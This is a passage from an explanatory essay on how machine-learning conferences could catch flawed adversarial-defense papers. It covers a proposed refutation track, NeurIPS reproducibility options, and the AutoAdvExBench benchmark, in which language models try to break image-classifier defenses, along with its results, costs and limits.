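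Independent testing before acceptance would address this problem, but it takes time and skill. Conference reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks. NeurIPS submissions grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to more than 27,000 in 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that reforming peer review to keep out flawed papers is impractical, and that correcting them afterwards makes more sense.

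Reviewers may be unable to run tests that require a new attack, but they can do simple checks. Conferences could ask reviewers of image defenses whether accuracy drops to the level of guessing when the attacker can turn every picture gray, and whether accuracy is ever higher under attack than without one. These checks would have exposed the problems in the Sabre paper in minutes.

### A conference track for refutations

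Schaeffer and colleagues, in a paper in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings, propose that conferences create a separate track for papers that challenge earlier work. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The original authors would take part in the process, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it challenges.

Researchers get little credit for correcting a single paper, which is one argument for such a track. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that the field does not usually treat breaking one defense as a research contribution, so published critiques tend to break eight to thirteen at once. This complicates Zhang's picture of a field that rewards attacks, since a new kind of attack may be enough for a paper but checking one published defense often isn't. In the blog post about Sabre, Carlini offers to buy dinner for anyone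 who breaks a defense from a top security conference before Carlini does.

Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss the objections that conferences already accept some important critiques in their main tracks, that a special track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and that refutations can be wrong, as in the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" case. They hope that strict reviewing and replies from the original authors would limit these risks. However, their significance criterion gives more weight to critiques of influential papers, so errors in the many little-cited defense papers might never be worth a submission.

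No major AI conference appears to have adopted the proposal as of December 2026. NeurIPS has come closest by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track of its 2026 conference (*MLRC 2026*). NeurIPS says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

This track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues want. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the study does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. It must also concern work published since 2025 in top machine learning conferences or journals, so a critique of Sabre, which appeared at a security conference in 2024, would not qualify. The main focus must be reproducibility, which is an awkward fit for a critique of a defense whose faulty test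 gives the same result every time. However, the call allows studies that go beyond the original experiments, so one that uses a stronger attack might be eligible.

Two other options cover part of the need. In 2026, authors can submit a paper to the NeurIPS main track as a "Negative Results" contribution, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that the result must be surprising. After more than thirty broken defenses, one more would surprise few reviewers. An impossibility theorem like the one for watermarks would have a better chance. ICLR accepts blog posts that highlight shortcomings in past work, and writers have presented accepted posts at the conference. In *A Call for Blog Posts*, the organizers acknowledge that researchers otherwise have mostly personal reasons to write them.

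### Automated attacks on defenses

Testing before acceptance would be more practical if software could do most of it. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language models can break image classifier defenses on their own. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues used software to narrow 612,495 preprints to 1,652 that might propose such defenses. They then manually selected the 211 papers with public code, leaving out near-duplicates such as minor variants of adversarial training. The code ran for 46 of these papers, yielding 51 implementations because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses have more than one version. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course.

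For each defense, a model receives the code, 1,000 images, and a limit on how far it may change each pixel. It must return altered images within that limit. The attack succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

| Model | Real defenses broken (of 51) | Course defenses broken (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 or 9 (the paper gives both) | 18 |
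| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 13 |

The best result on real defenses was about 21%. Giving a model the paper describing the defense did not help and sometimes made it less successful. Carlini, Rando and colleagues attribute this to models getting stuck before the description became useful. They also cite an earlier argument that people, too, learn more from a defense's code than from its paper.

These results are out of date. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current ones could probably break many more of these defenses.

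The benchmark also doesn't show whether a paper's claim is false. It uses standard limits on pixel changes, such as 8/255 for color photographs, regardless of the limit each paper chose. Some successful attacks could therefore fall outside the scope of the paper's claim. The team also warns that it may have simplified some defenses or used poor settings, and that its results don't definitively break the defenses.

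If a conference ran such a tool with each paper's own limit, a successful attack would be strong evidence against a defense, because anyone could check that the altered pictures stayed within the limit and fooled the classifier. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence that the defense is sound. Suppose that 80 of every 100 submitted defenses are breakable and the tool breaks 21% of those. It would expose about 17 and leave 83, of which 20 are sound. Surviving the test would therefore raise the chance that a defense is sound only from 20% to 24%. If the tool broke 90% of the breakable defenses, surviving would raise the chance to 71%.

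Cost would not be a serious obstacle. Carlini, Rando and colleagues paid $0.51 to $3.74 per defense for the language models. If 2% of the 27,000 NeurIPS submissions proposed suitable defenses, testing all 540 would cost about $2,000 at the higher price, plus the computers to run them. A newer model might cost more per defense, but the total would probably still be small for a large conference.

Testing defenses by running their code would be harder. The models broke none of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a software library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. A conference that treated every failed attack as a pass would reward authors for submitting code that is difficult to run, so it would have to require working code first. Defenses for language models would be even harder to test this way, because the result would depend on the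 error-prone judges described earlier.

Using language models only to read papers could make reviews depend even more on what authors disclose. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that language model reviewers rely heavily on the limitations that authors state, and often copy them word for word. Authors could exploit this by admitting only trivial weaknesses. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. In 37 of their 260 comments on weaknesses, they complained that the AI had said something was missing when it was in the paper. An AI reviewer could likewise report that a threat model is missing when the paper states one.

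An automated attack can test a defense without relying on the authors' account of how well they tested it. This raises q, the chance in the earlier inequality that someone notices a hidden weakness, so authors have more reason to disclose the weakness themselves. They would still have to state a threat model, because whoever runs the attack needs to know what the attacker is allowed to do.
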